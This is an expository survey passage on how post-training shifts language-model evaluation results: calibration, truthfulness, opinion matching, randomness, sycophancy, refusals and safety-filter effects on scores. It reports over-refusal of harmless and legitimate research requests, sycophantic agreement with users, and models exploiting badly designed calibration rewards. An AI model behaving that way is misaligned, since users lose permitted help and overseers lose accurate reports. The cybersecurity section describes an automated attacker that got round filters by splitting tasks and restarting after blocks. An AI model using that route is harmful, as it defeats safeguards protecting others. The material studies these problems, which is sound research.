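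They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. (The paper's text has "Gemini", but its list of models has Gemma.) The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning.

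Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

In one comparison of models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through DPO and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. However, the comparison covers only one line of models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. The theory allows for such cases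 because it predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data.

Step-by-step reasoning made even base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a GSM8K problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's most common answer is right, but its confidence, the share of solutions that reach that answer, is only 60%. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is far lower. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

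To check the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own final answers directly from the question. The models that learned this easily were also the well-calibrated ones. Most of the failures involved step-by-step reasoning, where the model would have had to give its eventual answer without the working.

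### Confidence stated in words

A tuned model with overconfident token probabilities may still be able to give a usable estimate of its confidence. A tester can ask it for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained with human feedback, these stated probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities. Stated confidence is also the only kind that most users of a chat product can see.

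Later studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and the method of measurement may be one reason. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five tuned models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 14.9% after a bare question and 73.2% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change reversed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

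Averaged over all 20, stated confidence had an ECE of 43 points, compared with about 31 for token probabilities, whether those were read after a bare question or after the original prompt. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probabilities read after the bare question (an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57), but worse than those read after the original prompt (0.76). So asking the model how confident it is can help, but does not always.

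Base models also state their confidence more accurately than tuned ones, at least in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for percentages, the ECE was 35 points for the base model and 51 for the tuned one with its chat template. These errors are large partly because the models had to rate each question's four options separately. A model that gave every option 80% would have an error of 55 points, since only a quarter of the options are right.

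Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. On MMLU, the tuned models were more confident in answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". A smaller test on GPT-5.2 gave differences of 11 and 22 points. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

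One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the position in the conversation may not account for the whole effect. The test went through all four options, so most of the answers labelled as the model's own were not the ones it would have chosen.

The study suggests moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is. On MMLU, this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 18 points when confidence was stated as a percentage and 26 when it was stated as a phrase, with no retraining. Much of the improvement may come from lowering confidence in all answers. That would not fix the problem Kim and Kang found when they supplied the answers, which was that stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

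### Repairing calibration after post-training

The simplest fix is temperature scaling. The tester chooses a temperature that minimises the calibration error on a separate set of questions and uses it to make the model's probabilities less extreme. At a temperature of 2, for example, a 95% probability in a choice between two answers becomes about 81%. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

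Xiao and colleagues compared this with a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary next-token loss on the correct letter, and tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
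|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu version) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Other language models judged the models' chat answers to be about as good as before. On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training material, fine-tuning still reduced the calibration error for all four models. Temperature scaling did slightly better for Llama and Vicuna, but much worse for the other two. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and a model that starts out better calibrated has less to gain.

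Fine-tuning can also damage skills that earlier training added. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on correct solutions that the model wrote itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct a tuned model's, without needing questions with known answers.

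For reasoning models, researchers are trying to make calibration part of reinforcement learning. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RL with verifiable rewards makes models too confident in wrong answers, and that optimizing for accuracy conflicts with optimizing for calibration when the weights are updated. Their method separates the two goals and keeps accuracy about level with GRPO. The reward needs careful design, because if it depended only on how closely confidence matched the result, a model could earn the full reward by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit badly designed rewards, and that their accuracy suffers most on harder questions.

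### Using confidence figures from another variant

Calibration measured on one variant does not carry over to another, even if both have the same accuracy. This matters for any system that acts on a model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built one that looks up documents only when the model is unsure of its answer. On TriviaQA, it made 58% of the possible lookups and achieved 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy. If a developer set the confidence threshold for such a system using a base model and then switched to an overconfident tuned version, more wrong answers would pass without a lookup.

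An evaluator has to measure calibration on the variant people will use, with the same prompt format, answer style and method of measuring confidence. Even for a single base model, a good calibration result on one-word answers does not apply when the model reasons step by step.

Developers seldom publish the calibration results that users would need. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3.

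## Tests of truthfulness, opinions and writing

Tests of honesty, opinions or style measure how a model tends to write. A base model has no single way of writing and imitates whichever writer fits the prompt. Post-training gives the model a default character, which it keeps unless prompted to adopt another. Variants with the same knowledge can therefore get very different scores on these tests.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, researchers gave models the first 500 words of published texts and compared the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. The base models continued the text, but the tuned models tended to treat it as a task, for example by summarising or rating it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human English texts. Its continuations differed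 from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other.

In Czech, however, most of the base models produced no usable text, instead repeating fragments or switching to English. How a tuned model writes by default also depends partly on its instructions. When given ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote English that was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt.

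### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, includes a question about whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. One of the wrong options is the proverb that you can't. People write this proverb so often that a model trained only to predict text may well choose it.

OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that RLHF then produced a large gain. RLHF barely changed exam scores, so the gain probably reflects a change in which answers the model favoured. But OpenAI did not check the RLHF data for overlap with TruthfulQA, so the model may have seen some of the questions in training. The RLHF-trained model also still chose some of the misleading answers. When a question asked for the surname of a rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

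Newer open models show a similar pattern. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and MMLU for several base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, tuned | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39% | 54% | 58% | 58% |
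| OLMo 2 7B | 38% | 45% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

The tuned models scored 6 to 17 points higher than the base models on TruthfulQA and at most 3 points higher on MMLU. Prompt format may account for some of the difference, because the base models received a plain prompt and the tuned models received their chat templates.

Human feedback may not be necessary for such a gain. Tülu 3 8B, built from the Llama 3.1 base model, rose from 41% to 50% on TruthfulQA after instruction tuning, then fell to 49% after DPO and 48% in its final version. OLMo 2 also made most of its gain during instruction tuning. OpenAI published no GPT-4 score for any stage between the base and RLHF models, so it is unclear which part of post-training raised GPT-4's score.

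### Opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls by Pew Research. They read the probability of each answer letter and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ options, the match between a model and a group is

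$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which responses would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the average match for OpenAI's davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-003 (trained with human feedback), and for AI21's j1-grande and its tuned counterpart.

| Group | OpenAI, base | OpenAI, tuned | AI21, base | AI21, tuned |
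|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

Santurkar and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's tuned models had shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. In the table, though, OpenAI's tuned model matches every group worse than its base model does. The match fell by 0.111 for very conservative people and by 0.057 for very liberal people, so the model shifted towards liberals only in the sense that its match with them fell less. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base.

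A narrower spread of answers explains part of the loss. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, while people within a group disagree. If a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that always picks the group's most popular answer gets a match of 0.67, but one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.83. A model can therefore score well by spreading its probability across the options, which may be why ada, one of the smallest models in the study, matched every group in the table better than the other eight models did.

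The political result may not apply to current models, since all nine models date from 2023 or earlier. Developers' descriptions of the models were also incomplete, so OpenAI's two models may differ in more than post-training. The narrowing has reappeared in newer models on nonpolitical tasks.

### Randomness and poetry

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared two Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to four tuned versions of each. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick. Most of the tuned models scored about ten times worse than the base models on a standard measure of unevenness.

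When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models spread them more evenly, but mainly because they avoided repeats. Only about one in 650 random sequences of ten such numbers has no repeats, yet a sequence without repeats was the most common result for every tuned model. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process does.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games. In 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. A random player would lose a third of the rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49%, and Meta's tuned version lost 67%. In a hiding game with seven places, a random player would escape 86% of the time. The base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's tuned version 31%. The version with only instruction tuning came second in three of the four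 combinations of game and model size, which fits the idea that preference training turns mild preferences into near-certainty.

West and Potts also ran poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and five from each of two tuned versions. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the three models were equally good. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it won on overall preference only once. Overall preference was related to pleasantness but hardly at all to originality, so training on preferences may do little to reward original writing. Four contests are too few to show how large the difference is.

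### Em dashes

A small experiment on punctuation in *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) suggests that the same change in training can have opposite effects at different companies. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays, and the tuned version used none in 9,241 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also a tuned model, used 10.6 per thousand words, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight essays by people.

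The Llama result is weak evidence of a reduction. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four em dashes would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Freeburg could not test the base version of GPT-4.1, so there is no comparison for OpenAI. OpenAI's post-training probably increased the number of em dashes, but its base model may already have used many. Em dash use also varies between models from the same company, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4 per thousand words. Anyone reporting an effect of post-training on style should therefore name the model and its developer.

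### Agreement with the user

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) includes an early test of sycophancy. The test gives the model a user's biography and opinions, then asks it to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or AI research. According to Yao and colleagues, the 2022 study found that large base models already sided with the user and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun tested OpenAI's base models on the AI research questions and found little or no sycophancy.

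*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three open models after each main stage of training. The table shows how often each model sided with the user; 50% would be neutral.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
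| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The base models were already sycophantic, as in the 2022 study, but later training added another 20 points or more, and preference training was not the main cause of that increase. Most of SmolLM3's increase came during midtraining, before instruction tuning. The largest increase for OLMo 3 came from RL with verifiable rewards, even though that method rewards correct answers instead of pleasing ones.

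Other tests of sycophancy gave different results on the same models. When users asked for personal advice, the final models were more likely to validate them, avoid direct guidance and accept their assumptions. The average score for these behaviours rose from 41–53% in the base models to 74–87% in the final ones. When users disputed a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question, the final models abandoned it less often than the base models, with the rate for SmolLM3 falling from 66% to 43%.

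A model may change fewer answers because it holds them more firmly, without giving the user's opinion any less weight. Yao and colleagues separated these two effects in multiple-choice tests of 13 base and tuned models. They defined a model's lead as

$$\text{lead}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

and the push as the amount by which a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" reduces that lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose the push is 2 for both variants. A base model with a lead of 1 will switch to the suggested answer, while a tuned model with a lead of 5 will keep its own, although the suggestion moved both equally.

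Post-training made the top answer's typical lead over the second-best answer 2 to 20 times as large, and this same sharpening damages calibration. The base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the final model ranked two kinds of suggestion in the same order as its base model did.

The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the tuned models often abandoned theirs, including on some questions where they had been most certain. This effect varied by training recipe. DPO reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

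This seems to contradict the mathematics and medical results, in which base models changed their answers more often under objections. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used stronger objections, some with reasons and citations. A base model may treat these as evidence, much as it does a professor's claim, but be less likely to change its answer when the user only expresses doubt. The tests also differed in their questions and in how the models answered, so the reason is uncertain.

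### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A behavioural score for a base model describes the writers it imitates under a particular prompt. A 72% rate of agreement means that, after a person has given a biography and an opinion, the model usually assigns a higher probability to agreement than to disagreement. It does not show that the model has an agreeable character. A prompt that resembled a hostile online argument might produce the opposite result, so evaluators should try several settings. They should also report how many answers they had to discard, since base models often produce incoherent ones.

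Researchers still test base models because the results help show at which stage of training a behaviour arises. If it appears in the base model under several neutral prompts, later training cannot be its only source. If it first appears after instruction tuning, the instruction data are a more likely cause than human preference ratings. Developers need this information to decide which data to change.

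However, base models are an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 snapshots, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had the user disagree. In OLMo 3 7B, the user's disagreement initially raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. After 2,000 steps of midtraining, which included instruction data, the effect was 59 points. A tester who compared only the base and final models would have attributed that rise to ordinary pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the main increase came during instruction tuning. Newer base models may also have learned part of an assistant's character from text written by older chat models.

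Human preferences can also affect a model indirectly, through instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training in their three models, so the models had more opportunity to learn sycophancy from it. But other models that had already had preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples. Testing a model after each stage shows when a behaviour appeared, but proving the cause would require retraining the model with different data.

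A base model's behaviour is also a poor guide to when its tuned version will yield to pressure, even if their average scores are similar. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would most affect each final model from the behaviour of its earlier snapshots and of related models, after accounting for how those snapshots and models answered without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the snapshot taken after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a different tuned model built on the same base removed only 19%, and for the models in this comparison, predicting from the base removed at most 15%. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning, were more predictable from their base. An evaluator who wants to find the questions on which a released chat model is most easily swayed should therefore test that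 model or the snapshot just before it.

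## How refusals and safety filters change scores

A model that refuses a test question usually gets no marks for it, whether the refusal comes from its own training or from a separate filter. Its score can therefore fall even though it has lost no ability.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions on a test and gets a share $a$ of the others right. If refusals count as wrong, its score is

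$$S=(1-r)\,a.$$

A model that refuses 30% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 56% (0.7 × 0.8) if refusals count as wrong, and 80% if the tester leaves them out. If it had answered every question, it would have scored $(1-r)a+rb$, where $r$ is the share of questions it refused, $a$ is its accuracy on the ones it answered, and $b$ is the accuracy it would have had on the ones it refused. Since $b$ is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, that score could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

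Leaving out the refused questions amounts to assuming that $b$ equals $a$. That would be reasonable if the model refused at random, but refusals cluster in particular subjects. If the refused 30% were all virology questions, and the model would have got 40% of them right, its full score would be 68%, and the 80% figure would be 12 points too high. The reported score can also be too low, when a model refuses easy questions because they contain an alarming word.

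Two models are also harder to compare if they refuse different questions, because they have effectively taken different tests. The tester can compare them on the questions that both answered, but the result then leaves out any subject that either model avoids.

### Refusals of harmless questions

*XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It attributes over-refusal to excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. For example, a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to explain how to kill a computer program. Without a system prompt urging caution, Mistral's model did not over-refuse, but it complied with more unsafe requests than the other models tested. Adding such a prompt reduced the unsafe replies but made the model refuse some safe requests.

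Current models rarely refuse XSTest prompts, but they still refuse many others. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public test sets. Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On OR-Bench-Hard, a similar set, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts and Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4%, about three-quarters of all refusals.

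Filters also interfere with benchmarks that were not designed to provoke refusals. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 14 puzzles it answered, some of which were among the hardest. Its published score was 0.023 because every missing answer counted as zero.

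The table compares four other Claude models. The last column is a new calculation from Eisner's figures.

| Model | Attempts blocked | Score on all 600 puzzles | Score on answered puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Fable 5 | 206 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Opus 5 | 176 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four models, ranks first if blocked attempts count as zero and last if the tester excludes them. The second ranking is more plausible, but its scores are also inexact because the filter did not block puzzles at random. It blocked all 120 puzzles that Opus 5 received in formal notation but only 56 of the 480 it received in prose. Eisner treats the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds.

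Answers can be missing because of technical failures as well as refusals. Eisner lost 157 answers from Kimi K3 and 50 from GPT-6 Astra to transmission failures, and recorded them separately from refusals. Counting every missing answer as a refusal would have overstated how often these models refused.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's score on a biology test. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same biological research prompts and found outright refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that its designers wrote as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with risk. If it refused 57.9% of the questions on a biology exam, it could score at most 42%, however much biology it knew.

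Kimi K2.6, the model with the 94.9% rate, answered 599 of Eisner's 600 puzzles, while Fable 5.1 answered almost none. A model's refusal rate in one subject is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

### Hedged and empty replies

Many replies fall between a clear refusal and a full answer. A model may discuss the topic in general terms and add warnings but leave out the requested detail. If the grader treats this as an attempt, the model appears not to know the answer. *RefusalBench* compares the rate of outright refusals with a looser measure that also counts hedged replies. The looser measure was higher by 18.0 percentage points on benign prompts and 13.5 on prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses, so hedging was more common where the risk was lower.

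A simple grader that looks for openings such as "I'm sorry" misses polite evasions and mistakes an apology followed by a full answer for a refusal. Scoring by answer letters hides refusals completely, as it did when Llama 2 7B refused every question in one section of MMLU.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives explicit rules for scoring BioTIER, a biology test with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones. Any reply that addresses the substance of the request counts as an answer, even if it is wrong, incomplete or full of warnings. Blocked and empty replies count as refusals. The Beam model scored 64.6% on the high-risk requests, the second-highest of 13 models. These rules suit a safety test, but they mean that an empty reply caused by a technical fault would raise the safety score, while the same reply would lower the score on a test of ability.

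### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights, and their 5.1 successors also share weights with each other. Fable 5 has extra safeguards called classifiers, which are programs that monitor the exchange for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI models. Differences between Fable 5's and Mythos 5's scores therefore come from the safeguards and from chance, not from what the model learned.

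When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic says its apps pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The developer API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. A test run with the fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore mixes two models' scores, while the same test without it may record a zero for each blocked request.

The system card has results for both configurations on only a few tests. Fable 5's scores include work that Opus 4.8 took over.

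| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | harder software repairs | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | using a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Toolathlon | office and research tasks with tools | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

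Only Terminal-Bench has a clear gap. There, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. If they had succeeded at Opus 4.8's average rate and the others at Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the filtered tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when continuing another model's work.

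Without the fallback, the score would have been much lower. If every filtered attempt had failed, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, and it would have scored about 70% if the remaining attempts had succeeded at Mythos 5's average rate.

In long tasks, a filter may not fire until the model has done considerable work. In ExploitBench, a model must build attacks on known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and it has up to 300 turns. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, reasoning that its classifiers fired consistently across these tests and so its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. That inference is reasonable for tasks the classifiers stop early, but less certain for tasks on which Fable 5, the stronger model, has already made progress. A published score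 would have shown whether the two models' results differed.

Anthropic also omitted Fable 5's score on ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, because the classifiers block this kind of work. It found that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at reading figures from biology papers, because the classifiers flagged the images, but it did not say how much worse. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA, which includes biology and chemistry questions, but the card has no GPQA score for Fable 5, the public product.

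In Anthropic's over-refusal test, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. These low rates can be consistent with the many blocks on Terminal-Bench because the test used single requests across 16 policy areas, while Terminal-Bench involves long technical tasks. Anthropic also ran the test with model switching on, so a request that the classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered probably did not count as a refusal.

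### When safeguards change the ranking

Opus 4.8 has cybersecurity filters of its own. Anthropic tested it and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, with those filters on and off.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.7, filters off | Opus 4.8, filters off | Opus 4.7, filters on | Opus 4.8, filters on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Firefox: working attacks | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
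| Firefox: at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

Without filters, Opus 4.8 also outscored Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench, completing an average of 5.45 of the 16 steps towards a full attack, compared with 3.66. The two were roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz, where models must find and exploit flaws without hints. With filters, Anthropic judged the two models generally comparable.

On CyberGym, the filters reversed the order of the two models. Opus 4.8 was slightly better than Opus 4.7 at reproducing security flaws, but the filters had a larger effect on it, so Opus 4.7's filtered score was seven times as high. A customer can still use the 1.0% score to judge whether the product will do this work, but it is useless for measuring progress between the two models.

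A filtered score reflects direct attempts at the task, and a determined attacker may get further. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a cyber task into smaller pieces and start again after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, with both models' default filters on. With Fable 5 it completed 5%. These tasks were easier than writing a full attack on Firefox, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the table. The results still show that an attacker may be able to use an ability even when the model scores zero behind a filter. Tests for dangerous capabilities therefore often use helpful-only models or switch the filters off.

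### The safety tax

Safety training could also damage a model's ability to reason, which would lower its scores even on questions it is willing to answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in three reasoning models built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each model five times over on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, had the same short reasoning before every refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning written for each request.

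The table gives the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The last column shows how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Math-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

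DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three reasoning tests than the ordinary Qwen model it came from. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning the "safety tax".

The study measured accuracy and the share of harmful answers, so its results do not show whether the model refused a mathematics problem or answered it wrongly. Refusals alone would explain the fall on Math-500 only if the model had refused 47% of the problems. That seems unlikely for ordinary mathematics, though training only on refusals could make a model refuse far more often. Another possible cause is the fixed reasoning in the training data, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning early. If so, the model might still be able to solve the problems when prompted to reason at length.

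The evidence that training on SafeChain lowers reasoning scores is weaker. Scores fell by three problems on AIME 2024, 14 on GPQA and 21 on Math-500. By the rough method used for the GPT-4 exams, only the Math-500 drop is larger than two standard errors. Still, all three scores fell, whereas SafeChain's developers had reported that their data improved some reasoning scores.

The other two models were tested only on GPQA, and SafeChain affected them differently. DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen answered two fewer questions correctly, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because another DeepSeek R1 model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so the data resembled what this model already produced. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

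Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the loss into its definition, according to which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It adds that existing remedies reduce the loss but leave a slight one. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax in a way that allows it to be zero:

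$$\text{tax}=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ is the model's weights before safety training and $\theta$ is its weights afterwards. This is easier to test, but if refused questions count as wrong, the formula treats over-refusal as lost reasoning. A tester who wants to separate the two needs to count the refusals and compare the models on problems that both attempted.

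Proposed remedies change either the data or the training method. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with several automatically checked rewards. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites research that found a better balance between safety and ability when the reasoning in the safety data was shorter. Short reasoning written for each request may have a very different effect from the same few words repeated 1,000 times, which could explain why DirectRefusal did damage even though its reasoning was short.

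The experiments by Huang and colleagues are also harsher than much commercial training, because their last stage contained only safety examples, while the developers of InstructGPT and Olmo 3 mixed in general material. The large drops in scores after DirectRefusal show how much a crude method can harm a 32-billion-parameter model, but they are not an estimate of how much safety training lowers the scores of a current commercial model.

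### Base models that refuse

Testing a base model does not avoid all these problems, because base models can refuse requests without being trained to. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

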